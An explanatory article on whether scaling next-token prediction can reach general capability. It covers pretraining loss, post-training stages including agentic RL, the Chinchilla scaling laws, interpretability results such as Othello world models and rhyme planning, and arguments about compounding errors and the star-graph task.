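# Can scaling next-token prediction reach general capability, and how much of recent AI progress comes from agentic training?

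## What does it mean to call a language model a next-token predictor?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns more text. The network is in effect one very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Developers begin by training the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights until it gives high probability to the text that actually follows each passage. This is why these systems are often called next-word predictors or, more exactly, next-token predictors.

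Two disputes depend on that description. The first is whether next-token prediction, given enough data and computing power, leads to general capability, roughly the ability to do most of the cognitive work people do, including unfamiliar tasks. The second is how much recent progress comes from another kind of training, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for the result changes its weights. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), AI companies used most of their computing power for next-token prediction before 2024, then moved a growing share of their training budgets to later stages of training during that year. Models became much better at long tasks over the same period.

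### Tokens and the pretraining loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given some text, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

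Pretraining uses the same distribution in another way. The text already exists, so at every position there is a fact about which token came next. Training pushes down a number, the loss, that measures how far the model was from expecting it:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it. This loss, called cross-entropy, is the average negative log probability of the true token.

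Suppose a document contains "She filled the kettle and put it on the", and the next token is "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.5, the loss at this position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If further training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6, and spreading probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would give 11.8. The loss here depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so giving probability to "hob" doesn't reduce it, even though "hob" would have been just as sensible. Over many documents, though, a model minimizes its average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs. The loss doesn't measure truth, so where documents repeat a falsehood, the model lowers its loss by giving the falsehood a higher probability.

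DeepSeek trained the larger of its two models this way on 33 trillion tokens. The label "next-token" is already slightly loose at this stage. DeepSeek also trains an extra module to predict one token further ahead, and weights that module's error by 0.3 for most of the run. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) learns during pretraining to match a teacher model's token scores. Both variants are still imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce given examples.

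### From base model to finished model

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lays out a full sequence of training stages with quantities attached.

| Stage | What happens in GLM-5 | What each update moves the model towards |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model predicts tokens in a corpus of 27 trillion, mostly web pages, code, books and papers | The token that came next |
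| Mid-training | The same exercise on about 1.5 trillion more, with longer documents, software repositories and synthetic records of agents at work | The token that came next |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The same exercise on chosen examples of good answers and task solutions | The next token of the example |
| Reasoning RL | The model attempts problems in mathematics, science and code, and a judge marks each attempt right or wrong | A higher score |
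| Agentic RL | The model works through many-step tasks with tools, among them more than 10,000 in software engineering | A higher score |
| General RL | The model answers everyday requests, and rules and other models grade the answers | A higher score |
| Distillation | The model writes its own answers while its earlier versions serve as teachers | The teacher's probability for each token |

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When a program can check the result against a known answer or a test suite, this is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Andrej Karpathy, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), calls RLVR the major new stage of 2025. Agentic training is post-training, mostly RL, on multi-step tasks in which the model uses tools and sees what they return. It takes place in environments,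 each of which combines a task with its tools and a scoring check. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

Developers usually call the model produced by the stages in the table's first two rows a base model, and they call the stages in the rows below post-training. Other laboratories arrange the later stages differently. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agentic work and instruction-following, then trains one model to match them all. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts a preference-tuning stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, between fine-tuning and RL.

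Base models have also become hard to distinguish from post-trained ones. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training to prepare the model for post-training, and DeepSeek put agentic data there. A base model of 2026 has therefore already been trained to imitate a good deal of question-answering and tool use, so these models can't cleanly test what pretraining on ordinary text can do alone.

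### Three things the phrase can mean

"Next-token predictor" can describe how a model produces its output. In this sense, it applies to every model in the table's sequence, because even the finished model outputs one probability distribution at a time, from which a program draws one token. This description implies little about whether the model plans ahead, since a person typing also produces one character at a time and can still know where the sentence is going.

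The phrase may instead describe what developers trained the model to do. That fits a base model exactly, and it fits supervised fine-tuning, but it does not fit RL. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, the model makes 32 attempts at a problem. A judge grades each attempt as a whole, and the training procedure uses the grades to determine which attempts to make more likely. There is no reference text to match, so two attempts can diverge at the third token and both be correct. The grade does not identify the right token at any position. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recalls that the group that coined the term RLVR first planned to call it RL with "ground truth" rewards. That ground truth would still have been an answer, not a sequence of tokens.

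In an article that Stephen Downes summarises, Garrin McGoldrick compares a chess system that predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play with one that chooses the move most likely to win, having learned partly from its own games. Both output a next move, but "predictor" suits only the system that copies grandmasters. The analogy slightly oversimplifies real models, because the same weights go through both kinds of training. GLM-5's final distillation stage even returns to having a target for every token, though a teacher model sets the targets and the student model generates the text.

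Finally, the phrase may describe what the network computes to produce a token. This can't be determined from the output format or the training target, so researchers have to look inside the network. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early example. A researcher named Radford trained a model only to predict the next character in a set of reviews, but it also learned to track whether a review was angry or happy, because the reviewer's mood helps predict the next character.

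### Piper, her readers and Alexander

In much of the public debate, people switch between these meanings without saying so. Kelsey Piper attacked the phrase in a 2026 article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, responding to Tyler Austin Harper's claim in *The Atlantic* that language models make statistically informed guesses about the next word and do not think. She installed GPT-2, an old base model, and gave it the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it continued that too, with text about the letters of a Mrs Taylor. Current chatbots answer the question and attempt the verse. Piper credits the difference to instruction tuning and RL, and concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from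 work done after the next-token predictor has been trained.

Piper's comparison with GPT-2 does not support that conclusion, because it changes the size and quality of the model along with the training stage. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Piper concedes that it is a very weak predictor. A strong base model does far better when the prompt makes the right answer a likely continuation. Given eight worked examples, the larger DeepSeek-V4 base model solves 92.6% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. With no examples, it writes correct code on the first attempt for 76.8% of the short tasks in HumanEval. GPT-2 therefore lacks seven years of larger and better pretraining as well as post-training.

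One of Piper's readers replied that Harper was right all along, because language models are next-token predictors at every stage. Fine-tuning, the reader wrote, merely shifts the distribution, and almost all the information sits in the base model. The reader is right that the model's output is always a next-token prediction, and Piper's account of training does not contradict this. The claim about where the information sits is harder to assess. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base stages of their 32-billion-parameter model and about nine on post-training, which seems to support the claim. But days of training do not measure shares of ability, and a short stage could greatly change how the model uses what it has stored. Nor do all developers regard post-training as a minor adjustment; *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes it as a process of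 "eliciting, refining and adding model capabilities". Experiments are needed to determine how much of the improvement from post-training comes from new capabilities rather than ones the base model already had.

Scott Alexander took up the same readers' objection in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues, without appealing to post-training, that the phrase confuses levels of optimisation, and he compares those levels in people and models. Evolution designed the human learner, as companies design the artificial one. According to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the human brain then learns largely by predicting its next sensation and correcting itself, much as a model learns by predicting its next token. This learning builds knowledge and procedures, which run on low-level machinery that nobody would guess from the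 outside. A child learns addition partly because adding is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but we do not conclude that the child is merely predicting the teacher.

As an example of the low-level machinery, Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude decides where to break a line of text. This is literally next-token prediction, because the line break is itself a token. He says the researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the current position in the line as points along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating one helix against another, which is very different from using a table of which tokens tend to follow which.

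The argument is a good one against concluding that a model does not reason because developers trained it to predict, but it does not show that models do reason, or how well. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the argument could be right and a system could still turn out not to be intelligent. Alexander's parallel depends on an influential but unsettled theory of the brain, and he calls the match between sensations and tokens close, not exact. He also grants that what a system was trained to predict will shape its strengths and weaknesses. That concession matters most for the question of general capability, since text and sensations may teach different things.

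### Three claims and a moving bar

Aside from the phrase itself, there are three claims to assess, and they need different evidence. The sufficiency claim is that pretraining alone, scaled up far enough, would produce general capability. The route claim is that language models can reach it with further training, whatever kind that is. The attribution claim is that agentic training produced most of the progress since late 2024.

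A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Zhipu's *GLM-5* opens by stating that artificial general intelligence requires more than scaling up model parameters. This comes close to denying the sufficiency claim, though pretraining can scale other things besides parameters. The same report presents a language model with three stages of RL as a foundation for general intelligence, which in practice is the route claim. Yann LeCun, by contrast, rejects the route claim, arguing that training on text leaves out things general intelligence needs.

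The attribution claim is independent of both. Someone could credit agentic training with nearly all the recent gains and still expect those gains to be confined to code and mathematics, where programs can check the work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) offers only limited support for the claim. It credits better training tasks and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" in its post-training, but the comparison is with the optimisation algorithm, which DeepSeek did not change. This comparison does not show how much post-training contributed relative to pretraining.

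Whether the sufficiency and route claims hold depends on what counts as general capability, and the people in this debate apply very different standards, mostly without defining them. Piper applies a practical one, that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to expect what a very smart and very motivated human would do. A reader found this hyperbolic and proposed harder tests, asking whether Claude could operate new software outside its training data without extensive documentation and hand-holding, and whether you would give it a credit card and let it book a trip. The reader also noted that Anthropic was advertising more than a hundred engineering jobs, which would be odd if its model could already do them. Harper denies that language models understand anything at all, and it is not clear that any task performance would change his mind.

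Under Piper's standard, the route claim was nearly settled in early 2026. Under the reader's, it was still open, though further progress could settle it. Under Harper's, benchmark results and most scaling research are irrelevant. The sufficiency claim also depends on the standard, because a base model that continues an instruction instead of following it fails Piper's test almost at once, even if it can solve the problem under a better prompt. Attribution depends less on the standard because it concerns gains that people have already measured, though the choice of measurements still matters.

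Piper anticipates a weakness in the reader's tests. If the standard is whatever machines cannot yet do, it will change each time they learn to do it. A definition based on most human cognitive work avoids this problem, provided it keeps the clause about unfamiliar tasks. Without that clause, a developer could in principle meet the definition by building a training environment for every existing occupation, and the resulting model might still be unable to do a job that had been left out.

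## Why might predicting text well produce general ability?

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so the claim that it is enough for general ability needs an argument connecting prediction with ability. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of that argument in March 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had suggested that a system trained to predict people could at most match them. Sutskever answered that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that the statistics of text come from people, whose thoughts, feelings and ideas a good enough predictor could deduce.

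Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Text records the results of processes in the world, human thinking among them.
2. Past a certain point, a model can predict text better only by modelling those processes.
3. Larger models trained on more text predict it better.
4. So scaling up prediction yields models of more and more processes, and therefore more general ability.

Few people dispute that text records such results, though it leaves a lot out. Many experiments support the link between scale and prediction. The argument depends mainly on the claim that better prediction requires modelling, and on the inference in the last line. That inference could fail, because a network could represent a process and still not use that representation in an unfamiliar task.

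### From text to the processes behind it

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the modelling claim with an interview. A student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. The transcript doesn't record that thinking, but the answer depends on it. A model that could predict a novel answer the first time it appeared would have to do the physics about as well as the professor.

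The example is slightly oversimplified, because most tokens in the professor's answer follow from grammar, physics vocabulary and the way professors talk, and a model can predict those without doing any physics. Only a few tokens depend on the professor's reasoning. The modelling claim is therefore about the final reductions in loss, after a model has learned everything easier.

If the argument works, it also removes the ceiling Patel had in mind. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a disease that nobody understands. One doctor records that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. The doctor can write this without a theory of the disease, but a theory would at least help a predictor that has to guess "fever" before reading it,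 so the predictor's task is harder than the doctor's.

Sutskever himself gave a different reason for expecting models to surpass people. He proposed asking a strong model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists, and expected it to extrapolate from ordinary people. This argument is weaker than the one from case histories. Training penalises a model for failing to predict the outcome of a case history, because the outcome is in the text, but it can't correct a bad extrapolation to an imagined person who has written nothing. Sutskever said the approach should work to a decent degree but not indefinitely. He also thought it quite likely that general AI would not take the exact form of the paradigm of the time, so his views support the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient less strongly than people often suppose.

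Another objection is that predicting tokens is too simple a goal to produce general ability. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research group on Google DeepMind's Gemini, addressed this in a December debate with Yann LeCun, Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). According to The Decoder, Brown compared token prediction to biological evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring produced great complexity because it operated on a massive scale. He added that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

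Evolution shows that a simple rule can produce general ability. It doesn't establish that scale leads there, because the same rule has also shaped bacteria and barnacles for a very long time without making them intelligent. It also leaves open how likely a different rule, such as next-token prediction, is to produce general ability. The Olympiad results come from models that had been through post-training, so they support the route claim more than the sufficiency claim.

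### Prediction as compression

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains why any model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it without loss, and why any lossless compressor can also be used to assign probabilities. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so likely outcomes get short codes. In the sentence about the kettle, "stove" takes one bit at a probability of 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. These code lengths are the pretraining loss, calculated with logarithms to base 2.

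Arithmetic coding uses such probabilities to compress text into a file. Delétang and colleagues illustrate it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the stretch from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives "I" a probability of 0.6, so the encoder keeps the corresponding 60% of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the encoder writes a seven-digit binary number that identifies the remaining interval. A decoder with the same model repeats the steps and recovers the text. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, so well-predicted text leaves a wide interval, which takes few digits to specify. Minimising the cross-entropy loss is therefore equivalent to minimising the size of the file.

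Why should a small file have anything to do with understanding? Because the shortest description of some data is often the rule that generated it. A list of a planet's positions over a century is long, whereas the law of motion and a starting point are short. The theoretical limit of this idea is the Solomonoff predictor, which mixes the predictions of every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. If S(x) is the probability that this mixture assigns to a text x, q(x) the probability that any single program assigns to it, and ℓ(q) the length of that program in bits, then

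−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The last term does not grow with the length of the text, so given enough data, the ideal predictor does practically as well as a program that contains the true process, whatever that process is. This is probably the argument's best theoretical support. However, no computer can run the Solomonoff predictor, and training a neural network is a very different kind of search. The inequality also concerns only the quality of the predictions, and a predictor can match the true process on the data without containing anything that resembles it.

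Researchers took compression seriously as a test of intelligence long before chatbots. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Shannon to Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence benchmark and the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia, launched in 2006.

Delétang and colleagues tested how well a language model compresses data other than text. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained mostly on text, a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. In their results table, Chinchilla reduced the images to 48.0% of their size and the speech to 21.0%, while the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. On either set of figures, it did better than PNG, a format designed for images (58.5%), and FLAC, a format designed for audio (30.3%). A network of 3.2 million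 parameters trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images. The ability to compress many kinds of data seems to come with scale and varied training data, though this comparison changes both at once.

These rates don't count the size of the compressor. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so a file that included the model would be about 140 times as large as the gigabyte it encoded. This makes it impractical as a compressor, but the result matters because it shows what the frozen network could adapt to.

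*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the scaling dispute as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic objects to this line of thought, arguing that Einstein was intelligent because he could arrive at relativity, and that adding the finished theory to Einstein would not make him more intelligent. If training did the compressing and the network is only the product, we can't necessarily infer from the network's quality whether it can find new regularities itself.

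Chinchilla's performance on images is a partial answer. Its weights did not change during the test, and it compressed better as it processed more of each sample, so the network itself was picking up regularities in material it had almost certainly never trained on. These regularities may have been shallow, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness. When Delétang and colleagues had the model complete the missing half of an image, the result looked much less noisy than one produced with an ordinary compression program, but was still incoherent.

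### What the scaling law predicts

The claim that scale improves prediction has a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because earlier text does not fully determine what comes next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

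Chinchilla itself came out of this work, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about a hundred times the computation, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The reducible part of the loss, everything above E, has halved. This raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the true token from 14.4% to 16.3%, where the maximum possible is 18.5%.

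Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants were inaccurate. They refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours of dots in a published figure. The original team had rounded the exponents when reporting them, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The published uncertainty was also implausibly small, since justifying it would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original lead authors confirmed the error in the fitting program.

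| | Constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss near the data but disagree about E, the irreducible loss. With the original constants, the larger model's predicted loss is slightly below the corrected value of E, which under the corrected fit no model of any size could reach. Arguments about what happens as models approach E rely on the least certain number in the formula. Patel, for instance, suggested in 2023 that a system at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour. This may be true, but the formula reaches E only when both N and D are infinite.

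Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies the same ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares three sets of figures for the models' sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%, and finds that the choice among them does not meaningfully change the result. The ratio only minimises training loss for a given budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models cost less to run.

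### What a lower loss does not tell

The scaling law predicts a model's average prediction error over all the tokens in a corpus. It has no term for skill at arithmetic, planning or law, so anyone who argues that scaling produces general ability must also explain why lowering the average error would produce skills like these.

There is evidence that better text prediction goes with better performance on other tasks. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as its older model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and a quarter of the data. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. It also averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) states the general claim in its title, using benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence,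 and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* cites it for the correlation between compression and task performance. Patel's believer adds that training on code improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language, which would be surprising if the model had learned only surface patterns in each.

The results for individual subjects are less consistent. Chinchilla beat Gopher by nearly twelve points in college physics, but scored 32% to Gopher's 37% in college mathematics, and also did worse in formal logic and econometrics. The mathematics exam has only about a hundred four-option questions, so chance could explain some of this. Still, a reader who knew only that Chinchilla had the lower loss would not have guessed that it would do worse in these subjects, and people strongly associate mathematics and formal logic with reasoning.

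Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a model can gain an important ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a model without it gives the right token a probability of 0.01. If the model acquires the ability and raises that probability to 0.9, its loss at that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. The hundredfold increase in computation in the example above lowers the average by around two hundred times as much. This gives some support to people who believe in scaling, since a small improvement in the loss may come with a large improvement in reasoning. But it also means that training offers little reward for rare abilities while the model still has more common patterns to learn, and that nobody can use the formula to predict when a given ability will appear.

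Some researchers have reported abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and have borrowed the word "emergence" to describe this. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reviews ways of measuring emergence and distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. The distinction matters because a model with many emergent abilities may still fail at unfamiliar tasks. Patel's sceptic makes a related complaint that many questions in the benchmarks of 2023 tested memory for facts.

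### Othello boards and planned rhymes

Loss and benchmarks evaluate a model's outputs. To find out whether learning to predict leads a network to model the process that generated its data, researchers have also examined its internal computations, preferably in cases where they know that process exactly.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The version that later work used most, described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), has eight layers and a vocabulary of one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It was trained on games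 in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. These games contain no strategy to imitate, and there are far too many possible games for the network to memorise, so it has to work out which moves are legal.

The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a second small network that predicts the state of each square from the first network's internal values, and it could recover the board. When they changed those values to encode a different position, the first network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in that position. This second result is more important because it shows that the predictions depend on the board information, while a probe alone might find information that the network never uses.

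Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy when matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the models had learned similar features. The results do not seem to depend on one architecture. However, Othello is a favourable case because it is a small closed world with exact rules and no noise, in which nearly every token depends on the state of the board.

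Language is much messier, and the best-known result there comes from a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute, whose components, called features, tend to correspond to single words or concepts. One couplet began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. According to Anthropic's summary, the team had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

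Training a model to predict one token at a time can still teach it to plan ahead. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, the computation at each position can use the results from all earlier positions. Training on an error at the end of a line therefore also adjusts what the network computes at the beginning. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a researcher on the project gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, the model must choose between "A" and "An" before it writes "astronomer", so looking one word ahead reduces the loss even on the article.

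The couplet shows that a next-token predictor can plan. The plan covers only one line, so it is weaker evidence about how far ahead such a model can plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training when the team examined it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

### Orbits without gravitation

One can predict a planet's motion well without knowing the law behind it. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and his geometry is enough to forecast where a planet will be next. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

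Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a model extrapolates from a little new information. If a network has organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples of the forces on planets should be enough for it to predict the rest correctly. The model predicted trajectories extremely well but failed this test. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, which searches for the equation that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's predicted forces and got a nonsensical law.

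This result contradicts the simple version of Sutskever's claim, that good prediction means understanding the reality behind the data, but it is compatible with the Othello result. If a network misplaces a disc on the Othello board, it soon makes wrong predictions about which moves are legal. Those errors raise the loss, so training pushes the network to track the board accurately. A network that has learned the ellipse but not the force makes no such errors, so it can reach a low loss without learning the force. Training on prediction seems to produce whatever structure is needed to predict the training data, which is sometimes the true process and sometimes a simpler substitute.

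A defender of the argument can reply that orbits are too narrow a training set. Ordinary text also describes tides, falling objects and satellites, and one law of gravitation would compress all of them better than a separate rule of thumb for each. A second reply is that language models can learn Newton's law directly from textbooks. The first reply is reasonable, and the Solomonoff inequality gives it some support, but experiments are needed to show whether training a real network finds the common law. The second reply does not help with unfamiliar tasks, where nobody has written the law down yet.

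More data of the same kind did not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which revisits the orbit study, notes that a transformer the size of GPT-2 did not learn gravitational forces even when trained on up to 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for the explanation in inductive biases, the preferences for some solutions over others that come from a network's design and training. If that is right, developers may need to change a network's design for it to learn the underlying law, and an argument based on scale alone is incomplete. These networks are small and were trained on one kind of data, so the result cannot establish what a frontier model has learned from the whole internet.

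By November 2025, Sutskever had become more doubtful about how well the models apply what they learn. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025), he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

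## Does the next-token objective have limits that scale cannot remove?

Sutskever's complaint about generalisation leaves open whether larger models could fix the problem. Some critics think they can't, because next-token prediction itself is the cause. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame the objective for poor planning, accumulating errors and wasted computation, and survey five families of methods that might replace it. The technical case for a permanent limit rests on four arguments about long outputs, looking ahead, the computation behind each token, and the abilities of the people whose text the model imitates.

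### Errors that compound

Suppose a model gets each token wrong with probability e, and one wrong token spoils the answer. The probability that all n tokens are right is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000, for 1,000 tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this form of the argument to Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models of this kind were doomed. The odds fall even faster when the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where moving N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to this puzzle with an error rate of 5% per move. The chance of success is 20% for five discs, which need 31 moves, and practically zero for ten discs, which need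 1,023.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same everywhere, that errors are independent, and that nothing written later can repair a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a recent defence of the argument, states the last assumption explicitly as the claim that extending two texts never brings them closer together. This holds for a telephone number, where one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong, but it fits reasoning badly because a model can detect an error, point it out and redo the step.

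If a model can recover from errors, its probability of being on track need not fall to zero as the output grows. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) includes a chance c that a computation that has gone wrong gets back on track at the next step. If c and the error rate e stay constant, the probability of being on track settles at c/(c + e), which is 91% for e = 0.01 and c = 0.1. But the error rate may rise, because irrelevant text accumulates in the context and can distract the model. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which earlier mistakes raise the failure rate by a constant factor at every step, but does not fit it to data.

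*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* claims that dependence between errors can only lower the success rate, because one error makes the next step harder. This seems wrong if success means a run with no errors. A run fails at its first error, so later errors in that run don't lower the success rate further. For a given average error rate, more runs are free of errors when the errors cluster together.

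The risk of error also varies between tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry almost none, the chance that the whole text is correct is about 40%. The paper also supposes that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, in which case this chance would fall even more slowly with length. But it fits no curves to test this, and if the share of risky tokens stays fixed, the chance still falls exponentially.

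Even if its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't describe a limit that scale cannot remove. The probability of success falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, so halving the error rate e doubles that length. The length is 69 tokens at e = 0.01 and about 6,900 at e = 0.0001. The formula doesn't determine how far scale can lower e, which is an empirical question.

### The star graph

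*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that the compounding argument assumes the model has learned to predict each step accurately and only makes occasional errors. If so, a program wrapped around the model could check each step and back up after an error. But the paper argues that on some tasks, training never produces an accurate predictor in the first place.

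They attribute this to teacher forcing, the practice of training a model to predict each token from the true tokens before it, never from its own output. If the model favours "shelf" where the document has "stove", training raises the probability of "stove" and then continues as if the model had written it.

The test task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path between them. For example, suppose the connections are 61→20, 7→15, 88→42, 7→3, 15→88 and 3→61, the start is 7 and the goal is 42. The answer is 7, 15, 88, 42. The easy way to find it is to work backwards, since only 88 leads to 42, only 15 leads to 88, and only 7 leads to 15.

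Under teacher forcing, the model already has "7, 15" when it must predict 88, so it can look up the one connection that starts at 15 and ignore the goal. It can then get 42 the same way. This trick fails only at the first step, because two connections leave 7 and the model has to know where each path ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The model masters the cheat early, and after that only the first step pushes it to learn the real method.

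A network learns very little from that step alone. Working backwards takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node, so a network that has most of the method right scores no better than one that has none of it. Partial progress therefore gives training no signal to follow. If each of l stages has C candidate operations, there are Cˡ combinations to search. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that this is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so knowing only some of the digits doesn't help.

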